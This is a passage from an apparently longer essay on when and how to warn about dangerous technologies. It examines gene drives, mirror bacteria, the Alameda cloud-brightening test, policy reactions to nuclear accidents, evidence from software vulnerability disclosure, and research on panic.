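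Esvelt, then at Harvard, realised in 2013 that CRISPR, a new tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, could make gene drives practical. He and his colleagues published the idea in July 2014. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* described the use of gene drives at the time as "largely theoretical". They described ways to limit a drive's spread or reverse its effects, and called for public discussion. Two years later Esvelt asked in MIT Technology Review whether anyone had the right to run an experiment that could affect the whole world if it went wrong. He was therefore concerned about giving people a fair say as well as about safety.

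Keeping quiet would probably not have delayed the technology much. Two biologists in San Diego, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, independently built something very similar in fruit flies and published it in March 2015. Merkle had argued that somebody else would develop nanotechnology anyway, and for gene drives this proved true within months. That August, more than 20 scientists, including Gantz, Bier and Esvelt, jointly recommended laboratory precautions.

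Esvelt said in later interviews that he first considered whether a gene drive would make a good weapon. He decided it would not, because it spreads only from parents to offspring, anyone who sequences the DNA can find it, and a second drive can overwrite it. He sees more danger in information that could help someone start a pandemic, because a pandemic would spread much faster than anyone could produce a defence. In a 2018 article he urged scientists to be far more careful about sharing such information. He seems to favour publishing only when defenders have the advantage.

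He has also admitted that his 2014 paper, which warned people about gene drives, was wrong to suggest using them against invasive species. In 2017 he and Neil Gemmell, a geneticist in New Zealand, warned that the standard kind would probably spread far beyond where it was released. By then conservationists had become interested in the idea.

Field projects have moved slowly, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have released a working CRISPR gene drive into the wild. The best-known project, Target Malaria, hopes to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. It planned to start by releasing genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. According to Target Malaria, two government agencies in Burkina Faso approved a release in July 2025, and an ethics committee and the villages concerned also agreed.

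*After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes on 11 August whose offspring would be almost all male. A week later, officials sealed the project's facilities. *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APA News) quotes a ministry statement that all project activities had stopped and that officials would destroy the remaining samples. The government cited a lack of public support, while Kupferschmidt describes a disinformation campaign before a raid on the laboratories.

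Years of openness and the villagers' agreement had not protected the project. Burkina Faso's military government distrusted many foreign-funded organisations, so a different approach to publicity might not have helped. The halt was also crude, since the mosquitoes in the release it stopped did not carry a gene drive. However, opponents had an understandable reason to object early, because the release was a step towards mosquitoes that would cross borders, and the villagers could not consent for the rest of Africa.

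### Mirror bacteria: the private stage

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of most of them. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

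Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that chemists at Purdue University had already briefly raised the basic worry in response to the first mirror-image protein, made in 1992, and that Wired magazine mentioned it in 2010. These warnings were public, but the people who might build mirror bacteria took little notice. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government funder, and settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that "everybody—everybody—thought this was cool". The group included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. The chemists making mirror molecules knew little about the biologists' progress in building cells.

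Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun to study catastrophic biological risks, and from 2019 it paid for some of Esvelt's research, including work on mirror life. He became worried, but he was not an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022 he explained his concerns over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman raised the same concerns with ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him.

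By early 2024 the conversations had become an organised attempt to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. When he looked more closely, he realised that several earlier steps in the immune response depend on the handedness of molecules. Kate Adamala, who had shared an NSF grant to develop mirror cells, changed her mind too. Glass said he started to feel ill as he realised that much of his work over 20 years might be leading to a catastrophe.

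Privacy probably made these changes of mind easier, since nobody yet had a public position to defend. If the alarm had been mistaken, the scientists could also have dropped it before any newspaper printed it. Pusztai, by contrast, described his experiment with modified potatoes on television before other scientists had reviewed it.

In the second half of 2024 the group wrote a report and briefed the White House, American security agencies, the United Nations, the governments of Britain and Singapore, and research funders on what was coming. In December, 38 scientists in nine countries published their warning in *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. The private stage had lasted 34 months, counting from Esvelt's dinner with Relman.

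Their warning is the clearest recent example of a staged warning, although it may have begun as a narrow one, since Ornes does not describe any plan in 2022 to tell the public. Apparently nobody leaked the secret, which is not very surprising. If each of the 38 authors had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, there would have been a 68% chance that nobody did so that year.

### Why the scientists went public

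In the *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, the scientists accepted that drawing attention to a threat is not always wise, but thought it necessary in this case for two reasons.

One reason for a public warning was that well-intentioned researchers would probably create mirror bacteria if nobody objected. Many had wanted to for years, and funders in several countries had supported them. Researchers might even have made the bacteria more dangerous while trying to make them easier to grow. A private warning in 2024 could have reached the leading laboratories, but not the students who would be running laboratories in 2040.

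They also thought that publicity would help prevent misuse. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialised suppliers. A malicious group would therefore need help from people who did not know what they were contributing to. Warning these people would remove that help and give the group very little information it could use soon.

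This argument depends on how hard the work is. Publicity is much riskier for a weapon that one person could make in a garage, because there are no innocent helpers to warn. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, seems less confident than the report. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he told Harvard Magazine that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. If he is right, the warning may have been more useful to such a person than the report suggests, although the published work would have been available without it.

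Rivalry between states was another reason for openness. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a July 2026 report in which RAND, an American research institute, calls secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing". RAND recommends working with China from the beginning, because a country that suspects a secret programme elsewhere may start its own. Fudenberg and Koh's race model also supports warning all competitors at once.

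### How funders and international bodies responded

Adamala and colleagues recommended that no one conduct or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also proposed limits on making a few key components, but no new restrictions on most work with mirror-image molecules, some of which may become long-lasting medicines.

They also rejected relying on weakened bacteria, the safeguard biologists had adopted after Asilomar. The safeguard might fail, and once a safe version existed, somebody could build an unsafe one. They therefore saw no safer design that a warning could encourage.

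Many institutions have followed their advice. illuminem, a sustainability news platform, reports that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal in February 2025 against creating mirror life unless someone shows it would not pose severe risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large donors have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. In the United States, the National Academies planned a 2025 meeting on how to govern the work, according to Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life*.

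The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) endorses the main concern but states that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, calls for international guardrails well before anyone could create a mirror organism. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for RAND in November 2026, Glickstein estimates that creating one might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

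None of these measures is a law, and scientists disagree about what a law should prohibit. Adamala would ban the making of mirror ribosomes, the machines that cells use to make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly simple. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China thinks that mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. If he is right, a ban on mirror ribosomes would be premature and could block those medicines.

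Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete badly with ordinary bacteria, and he was not convinced of the value of raising an alarm so early. Others point out that some sugars on ordinary microbes already come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. Experiments with mirror molecules could settle part of this dispute, but nobody could test the whole claim safely, because that would require a living mirror bacterium.

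### The cloud-brightening test in Alameda

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. One proposed method, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine particles of sea salt into the air over the ocean to make clouds whiter. Critics worry that it could disturb rainfall and give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

On 2 April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began testing a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. According to The Daily Climate's *Cloud brightening experiment in California temporarily stopped*, the city demanded a halt on 4 May. According to EPA (2025), the experiment lasted only 20 minutes. *Cloud Brightening Study in California Is Halted by Local Officials* (Flavelle, 2024) reported that the officials cited questions about health. Consultants for the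 city soon concluded that the spray posed no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted to block the experiment.

City officials complained that nobody had told them about the Alameda test beforehand. E&E News' *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (2025) drew on more than 400 internal documents obtained through a public records request. It reported that the researchers were already discussing a much larger test with donors and consultants before the Alameda test began. The larger test would have covered 3,900 square miles of ocean off North America, Chile or south-central Africa, and would have gone ahead only if the first one succeeded.

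The College Fix's *Details emerge on University of Washington's secretive sunlight-dimming test* says that the researchers withheld information from local officials and the public to "avoid scaring them". A three-word quote from hundreds of documents is weak evidence of anyone's motives. The lack of notice is better documented, and it is consistent with the council's vote. If officials had cared only about the health effects, their own consultants should have reassured them.

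### Opposition that openness would also have met

Telling the city earlier might not have saved the test, because advance notice will not change the minds of people who object to an experiment's goal. The Daily Climate's *Local officials end cloud brightening experiment in Alameda, California* reports that experts generally supported the test but environmental groups feared it would lead to widespread geoengineering. An international campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes the technology as a climate policy.

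Harvard's balloon project is the best comparison. Its scientists, led by Frank Keutsch, wanted to release a small amount of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. They described the plan publicly for years, and Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee. In 2021 they planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

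Harvard had been far more open than the Alameda team and had published its plan online, but its experiment in Sweden failed too. The Saami Council opposed the technology itself and also complained that nobody had consulted them. In Australia, scientists have sprayed seawater over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020 with much less conflict. They aim to protect a reef that many Australians value, and that visible local benefit may have mattered as much as how they announced their work.

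Secrecy probably made Alameda more likely to refuse the experiment, though it wasn't the only reason. It more clearly harmed other researchers afterwards. In August 2025 the EPA told the public that the experiment might have been a precursor to a larger, undisclosed one. SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025) asked experts what the revelations would mean for later field experiments that were not part of the plan.

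Several states have since banned such work, but the Alameda test can't have caused the first ban, which both houses of Tennessee's legislature had passed by 1 April 2024, the day before the spraying began. Many supporters believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals from a secret government programme. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, and Florida's law allows up to five years in prison. These bans are crude. Florida's and Tennessee's cover cloud seeding, an older way to produce rain or snow, as well as experiments too small to affect the climate.

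Secrecy gave believers in the chemtrail theory a real example of scientists planning to alter the sky without saying so, though it did not create the theory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argues against the bans and asks researchers to reveal the "good, the bad, and the ugly" of these technologies. Bans are not inevitable. Alaskans are moving away from them towards close oversight of experiments, according to the federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

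### Trust, speed and control

Keeping an idea private damages trust less than keeping an experiment private. While Relman was consulting immunologists, no mirror bacterium existed that could hurt anyone, so people who later learned of the talks had little reason to feel cheated. The sprayer in Alameda, however, was running beside people's homes. Kant's publicity test, under which a policy is wrong if announcing it would defeat it, gives the same result. The mirror scientists could have announced a general policy of checking alarming ideas with experts before publishing them. But a policy of not telling a city about an experiment in case it objects would fail if it were announced.

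People also had good reason to believe the mirror scientists, because several of them lost something by speaking. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the group included recipients of a $3 million NSF grant to design and build mirror cells. Still, Open Philanthropy had paid for some of Esvelt's early research, supported the report and then helped fund the organisation that now coordinates the response. Cremer and Kemp's worry about small circles with a few rich donors applies here, even though the scientists came from nine countries and asked for criticism.

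There was time for the private stage because mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. But Gantz and Bier published their work on fruit flies just eight months after the 2014 paper on gene drives. If Esvelt had spent 34 months consulting experts privately about gene drives, other laboratories would have built them before he finished, probably with fewer precautions. Someone planning a staged warning therefore needs to estimate how soon others will make the same discovery, and to set a deadline for going public, as people who report software flaws often do.

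The scientists studying the risks of mirror bacteria had time to work out which research should continue, and funders and the WHO largely adopted their distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. State legislators banned climate experiments without making a similar distinction. But mirror bacteria are also unusually easy to give up, because they offer few benefits that chemists could not provide in other ways and no company was selling them. By contrast, Burkina Faso's halt on modified mosquitoes may lead to more deaths if the method would have worked.

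Responding to the warning about mirror bacteria has therefore not yet required much sacrifice. Giving up mirror ribosomes would be harder, because some laboratories want them for medicines.

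## Statistical studies: nuclear accidents and published software flaws

The cases so far, including nanotechnology and mirror bacteria, each happened once, so they cannot show how often public alarm does harm or how large the harm tends to be. Economists have come closer to measuring this in two fields where similar events happen repeatedly. After serious nuclear accidents, governments closed reactors or stopped building them, and researchers have estimated how many people died because power stations burned more coal and gas instead. These studies mainly show how harmful a frightened response can be. In software, people regularly find flaws that intruders could exploit. Some tell only the maker and others tell everyone, so researchers can compare the results. This is closer to the choice between a narrow and a broad warning, and the studies suggest that makers act faster once the public knows.

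### Reactors after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and released radioactive material. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared how quickly the number of working reactors grew before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power station. In their simplest comparison, countries added on average about 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Democracies added 0.7 fewer, while growth in other countries did not change. When the researchers allowed for national income, growth slowed in both groups, but much more in democracies.

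They then estimated how the slowdown affected people's health. Multiplying 0.301 reactors by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors. Satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 showed that the air in the nearest city became clearer when a nuclear plant opened, presumably because other power stations burned less fossil fuel. Using published estimates of how air pollution shortens lives, they calculated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They put the worldwide loss at 318 million years of life but warn against taking this figure literally.

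There are good reasons for that warning. When Makarin and colleagues let each country follow its own long-run trend, the estimated slowdown doubled, which would give 787 missing reactors instead of 389. They also multiply the number of missing reactors by the benefit of a whole plant. Many plants have several reactors, so this probably counts some of the benefit more than once. Finally, they could not subtract the deaths that accidents at the missing reactors might have caused.

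A more serious problem is that the number of new reactors fell as soon as Chernobyl exploded, too early for the cause to be that electricity companies stopped ordering them. A reactor takes many years to plan and build, so most of those that started up in the late 1980s were ordered in the 1970s. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could have had an effect sooner than cancelled orders, but some of the drop probably reflects decisions that companies made before 1986. The price of oil also fell by more than half in the months before the accident, which made every alternative to oil less attractive. A comparison of the years before and after 1986 cannot separate these causes.

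The draft's evidence about who took advantage of the accident is more convincing. British miners' unions sponsored some members of Parliament, and nuclear power threatened miners' jobs. After Chernobyl, these members averaged about 0.13 more speeches a month against nuclear power than other members did, when the average for all members was 0.02. They did not speak significantly more about hospitals or clean water, and members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. Most of the increase came from 1987 onwards, not in the weeks after the accident. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies became associated with votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, although the companies may have chosen to support politicians who were already changing their minds.

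These unions and companies resemble Kuran and Sunstein's "availability entrepreneurs", who deliberately spread a fear that suits them. Someone considering a public warning should ask which industries would profit from a ban, because those industries will probably help spread the alarm and may influence the rules that follow.

The slowdown may also have made some accidents more likely. Democracies that built few new reactors kept their old ones running, and the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Makarin and colleagues used records of past incidents to predict that older reactors are riskier. If they are right, fear of nuclear accidents led to a crude control that blocked safer designs and left more dangerous ones in use.

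### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

An accident is easier to connect to a decision when the decision follows within days. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power in the following days and weeks. The German government almost immediately took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and by the end of 2017 it had closed ten permanently.

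Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine learning model on hourly records of how power stations responded to demand, fuel prices and weather. They used it to predict what each station would have produced with and without the nuclear closures. Simply comparing German air pollution before and after 2011 would be misleading, because Germany was also building wind and solar power quickly and the price of coal was changing.

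The closures reduced nuclear output by about 53 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Power stations burning hard coal replaced more than half of this, and gas, lignite (a soft, dirty coal) and imports replaced most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and that the closures cost society about $12 billion a year in total. When they used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell by half.

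The later journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), has a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that this version uses data up to 2019, and that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost output after allowing for any investment in renewable energy that the closures may have encouraged. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also found that the closures increased carbon emissions.

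A decade before Fukushima, an earlier German government had decided to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the newer ones shortly before the accident, then mostly returned to the old plan after it. The estimated cost is therefore the cost of cancelling the extension, and some of it would have arisen even if Merkel had never granted one.

Whether the closures were a mistake depends on how likely another disaster was. The world's reactors have had two accidents of the most severe kind, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident in about a thousand years. The highest estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so closing ten reactors would save about $750 million a year on average. To justify even €3 billion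 a year, an accident in Germany would have to be more than four times as likely, or cost more than four times as much as that estimate. This calculation leaves out the cost of storing nuclear waste, and two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate. But the gap is large enough that the closures look like a crude control.

They were also popular, with 81% of Germans supporting them in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station.

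Japan stopped all its reactors after the accident, and electricity prices rose as companies imported fossil fuels to replace them. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied whether people died because they could not afford to heat their homes. Prices rose most in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, so the economists could compare cold-weather deaths in regions with large and small price rises. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population.

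By comparison, they report that evacuating the area around Fukushima caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and that radiation may eventually cause about 130. Their conclusion that higher prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the result from the large cities to the rest of the country, which would give about 4,600 deaths. That estimate may be too high if people elsewhere rely less on electricity for heating. Most of the deaths they attribute to the accident also came from a safety measure, the evacuation. The evacuation probably prevented some deaths from radiation, so not all of the deaths it caused were needless.

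### How much of the slowdown the accidents caused

American companies began cancelling reactors long before the accidents that people usually blame for the cancellations. The country's worst commercial nuclear accident happened in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released a small amount of radioactive gas. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) cites an earlier study by Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, which found that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident. Demand for electricity had been growing more slowly than companies expected, and reactors were costing far more than budgeted. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

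Management was part of the problem. In 1985 Forbes called the American nuclear programme the largest managerial disaster in business history. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Stricter safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors.

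Poberejsky and Gex nevertheless think that Three Mile Island caused most of the decline in American reactor construction. They point out that companies abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. To estimate the accident's total effect, they used a method called synthetic control. They combined other countries into an imaginary United States that had built reactors at the same rate as the real one before 1979, and compared the two afterwards. They concluded that without the accident, the United States could have had 200 more reactors today.

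The method assumes that only the accident made the real country diverge from the imaginary one after 1979, but cost overruns and cheap American coal could have done so too. Poberejsky and Gex also claim that each reactor would have been about three times as powerful, and that an electricity system of today's size would be 94% nuclear, which is hard to believe.

Their estimate also conflicts with that of Makarin and colleagues, who conclude that Chernobyl kept 173 American reactors from being built. If Three Mile Island had already stopped American companies from ordering reactors, Chernobyl could not have stopped them seven years later. The number of working reactors kept rising until the late 1980s mostly because companies were finishing the ones they had started earlier. The two studies appear to count many of the same unbuilt reactors but attribute them to different accidents.

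Other research also suggests accidents were only part of the cause. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) reviews the literature and finds only a handful of statistical studies on the question. It reports that one of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, found that economic growth made countries more likely to build reactors. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) calls the accident just one of the factors that make nuclear power hard to sell.

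However, public alarm can raise costs, so the two explanations overlap. Regulators often introduced new requirements during construction, which forced companies to redo work. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. This suggests that local opposition made reactors more expensive, although costs in those states may also have been higher for other reasons.

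The accidents probably deepened and prolonged a slowdown that had already begun. Fukushima is a reasonable explanation for Germany's reactor closures in 2011, but Chernobyl is a much less reasonable one for hundreds of reactors never being built. The reaction against nuclear power was also not permanent everywhere. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) reported renewed interest in it.

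### Why an accident is not a warning

Chernobyl had victims, so it probably frightened people more than a warning about a future technology would. Governments also had far more to destroy in 1986 than they would with a technology that nobody has built. They could close working power stations, and other stations could start burning coal the same day. A premature ban on a future technology would prevent benefits that people have never had, and they might never notice the loss.

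The nuclear studies show that B in the break-even inequality, the benefit that crude control destroys, can be thousands of lives. They provide little evidence about c, the chance that publicity brings crude control, because economists chose to study countries where it had already done so. They also leave out most of the good that came from the attention. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same design, and governments promised to notify each other of accidents that could affect other countries.

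The Chernobyl accident also followed a warning that was given to only a few people and failed to prevent it. In 1983, physicists starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania noticed that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. According to a 1992 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the designers told other organisations and promised to correct the problem, but had not done so by 1986. The operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger, and lowering the rods probably helped to cause the explosion. Some of the harm from the public's reaction therefore resulted from telling too few people beforehand.

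### Telling the software maker first

Software flaws are a more direct comparison because the people who find them choose whom to tell. A flaw is a mistake in a program that an intruder could use, for example to read someone's email. The maker can usually correct it with a small update called a patch, but users are safe only after they install it.

Until the early 2000s, people who found software flaws argued fiercely about how to disclose them. Some told only the maker, who might ignore them for years. Others published everything at once, which warned users but also helped intruders. Most large companies and security researchers now favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not a patch is ready. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to makers, normally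 waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a patch by then, the team gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details.

These practices closely match the options for warning people about a dangerous technology. Publishing a flaw at once warns everyone, telling only the maker keeps the warning narrow, and coordinated disclosure warns the maker first and the public on a set date. Coordinated disclosure also eventually gives public credit to the people who find flaws, as the physicists' secrecy plan of 1939 would have done for its participants.

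### Whether publication speeds up patches

In 2010 Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang published the best-known study of how software makers respond to the disclosure of flaws. They used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, to compare how quickly makers patched flaws before and after the public learned of them. At any given moment, a maker was almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public.

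Suppose a maker has a 1% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day. The chance that the flaw has been patched would reach 50% after 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, it would reach 50% after 27 days. Makers also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source makers, who let anyone read their code, were faster than companies that keep their code private.

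The published flaws were not a random sample, which could bias the result in either direction. Finders may publish sooner when a flaw is easy to fix, making publication look more effective than it is. They may also publish when a maker has been ignoring them, making it look less effective. The data come from a time when many companies had no team for dealing with reports. But the effect is large, and it has a plausible explanation. Users suffer most of the harm from a secret flaw, while the maker pays for the patch. Once the flaw is public, the maker also risks losing customers.

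In a theoretical model from 2008, Arora, Telang and Hao Xu showed that this leads makers to release patches later than is best for society, and that a suitable deadline can make them release patches sooner. They did not recommend publishing every flaw immediately, because users need protection while the maker works on a patch.

Competition also seems to help. Another study by Arora and colleagues examined flaws shared by several companies' products and found that companies patched faster when more of their rivals had the same flaw. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, additional competitors make every team less careful. The difference is probably that customers can see which company is late with a patch but not which laboratory has skipped a safety test.

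More recent figures suggest that deadlines work. Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws to software makers under its 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021, and the makers fixed 93% of them. The average time to a patch fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. The figures have no comparison group, so other changes in the industry may explain the improvement. Google is also powerful, and a maker might take longer to answer an unknown student.

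### Whether publication brings more attacks

Publishing a flaw at once could leave users worse off, even with faster patches, if it also attracts intruders. Suppose it multiplies the number of attacks per day by k and reduces the average wait for a patch by a factor of 2.5. The total number of attacks before the patch is the daily number multiplied by the wait, so publishing at once reduces the total only if k is less than 2.5. This calculation leaves out attacks after the patch is released on people who have not installed it.

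In 2006 Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar tried to measure the change in attacks using honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do. On average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or public ones without a patch. But after allowing for the time since each flaw became public, they found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks at first, while a patch for a secret flaw caused a sudden increase that then faded. Attacks on secret flaws grew slowly until publication and declined rapidly afterwards.

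The sudden increase probably occurs because intruders can compare the patched program with the old one and work out what the maker changed. A maker therefore can't fix a flaw without revealing something about it, so keeping the details out of the newspapers protects users less than it seems to. An important limit of the study is that honeypots mostly record intruders who attack large numbers of computers indiscriminately, and miss a spy who uses a secret flaw against a single embassy.

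Two later studies found larger dangers from publication. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș examined records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that intruders had used before the public knew about them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That is far above 2.5, but it is the most extreme result, and many of the attacks came after a patch was available.

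In 2015 Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared software flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they reported through more limited channels. This is the closest measured comparison of telling everyone with telling a few people first. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. Limited reporting therefore mainly provided time, which helps only if the software's maker uses it to write a patch.

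Newer figures suggest that this advantage may be shrinking. VulnCheck, a security company, reported that about 32% of the flaws it newly identified as exploited in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were published, up from about 24% in 2024. It counted only flaws that intruders had used, so the figure does not measure how dangerous a typical flaw is. But it does suggest that intruders already knew about many of the worst flaws by the time they were published, and that secrecy was mainly keeping the information from users.

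In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of a compromise. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. The purpose is to give companies that build on the product time to prepare. The notice could also create an attention hazard by drawing intruders to the product, and no one has yet published a comparison showing how large this effect is.

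### Makers, patches and deadlines

Private warnings are much easier to give about software flaws than about a future technology. Flawed software has an identifiable maker, who can usually correct the flaw within weeks, and whoever found it can check whether the patch works. Someone who foresaw the dangers of nanotechnology in 1986 had no company to write to and no patch to ask for. The software studies therefore probably overestimate how much technologists would achieve after a private warning about such a technology.

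Studies of published software flaws may overestimate how much a public warning about a powerful technology would help attackers. An intruder can use a published flaw within hours, but the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought nobody could make them for at least a decade. Publicizing a distant danger gives defenders more time to prepare, although it may also start a race to develop the technology, which publishing a software flaw rarely does.

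The finding about pressure is more likely to carry over, because it depends on incentives rather than on computers. Even companies that knew what was wrong and how to fix it moved faster when outsiders knew too. Laboratories that compete for money and prestige have similar reasons to put off safety work, and fewer customers to punish them for it. This is evidence for warning technologists first and the public later, rather than never warning the public.

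However, a deadline for a dangerous technology would be harder to enforce. Project Zero can publish an unpatched flaw because the likely damage is tolerable and the maker will probably respond within days. A scientist who knew how to make a dangerous virus could not reasonably threaten to publish the recipe if other laboratories ignored her. She could only threaten to reveal that the danger exists, which would put much more pressure on laboratories that depend on public money or permission than on those that do not.

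## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to warnings

Experimenters can control who hears about a danger, unlike the economists who studied reactors and software flaws. Experiments on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly found small changes of opinion. Surveys show that most Americans want more regulation of AI but that other issues matter more to them when they vote. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns did restrict or ban data centres, which house the computers that run AI, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with warnings of catastrophe.

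### Panic and alarm

Disaster researchers usually define panic narrowly, as terror that makes people flee or save themselves without regard for others, and they have found it to be rare. On 11 September 2001, nearly everyone in the World Trade Center below the floors the aircraft hit got out, and survivors described strangers helping each other down the stairs.

This research is about people in immediate physical danger, so it is weak evidence about how people would react to a danger decades away. It also does not rule out alarm, meaning fear that changes what people buy or how they vote. The parents who stopped buying apples during the Alar scare were alarmed rather than panicking, but growers still lost a lot of money. Alarm is therefore a much stronger reason than panic to worry about the effects of a public warning.

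Officials often expect panic anyway. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites can fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. Their examples include the American government's response to the 2001 anthrax attacks, when somebody mailed deadly bacteria to politicians and journalists. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it does not show how often officials make these mistakes. But fear of panic can do damage if it delays a warning. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the mayor of New York encouraged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. Anyone who followed his advice lost time they could have used to take precautions.

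### Balanced information about nanotechnology

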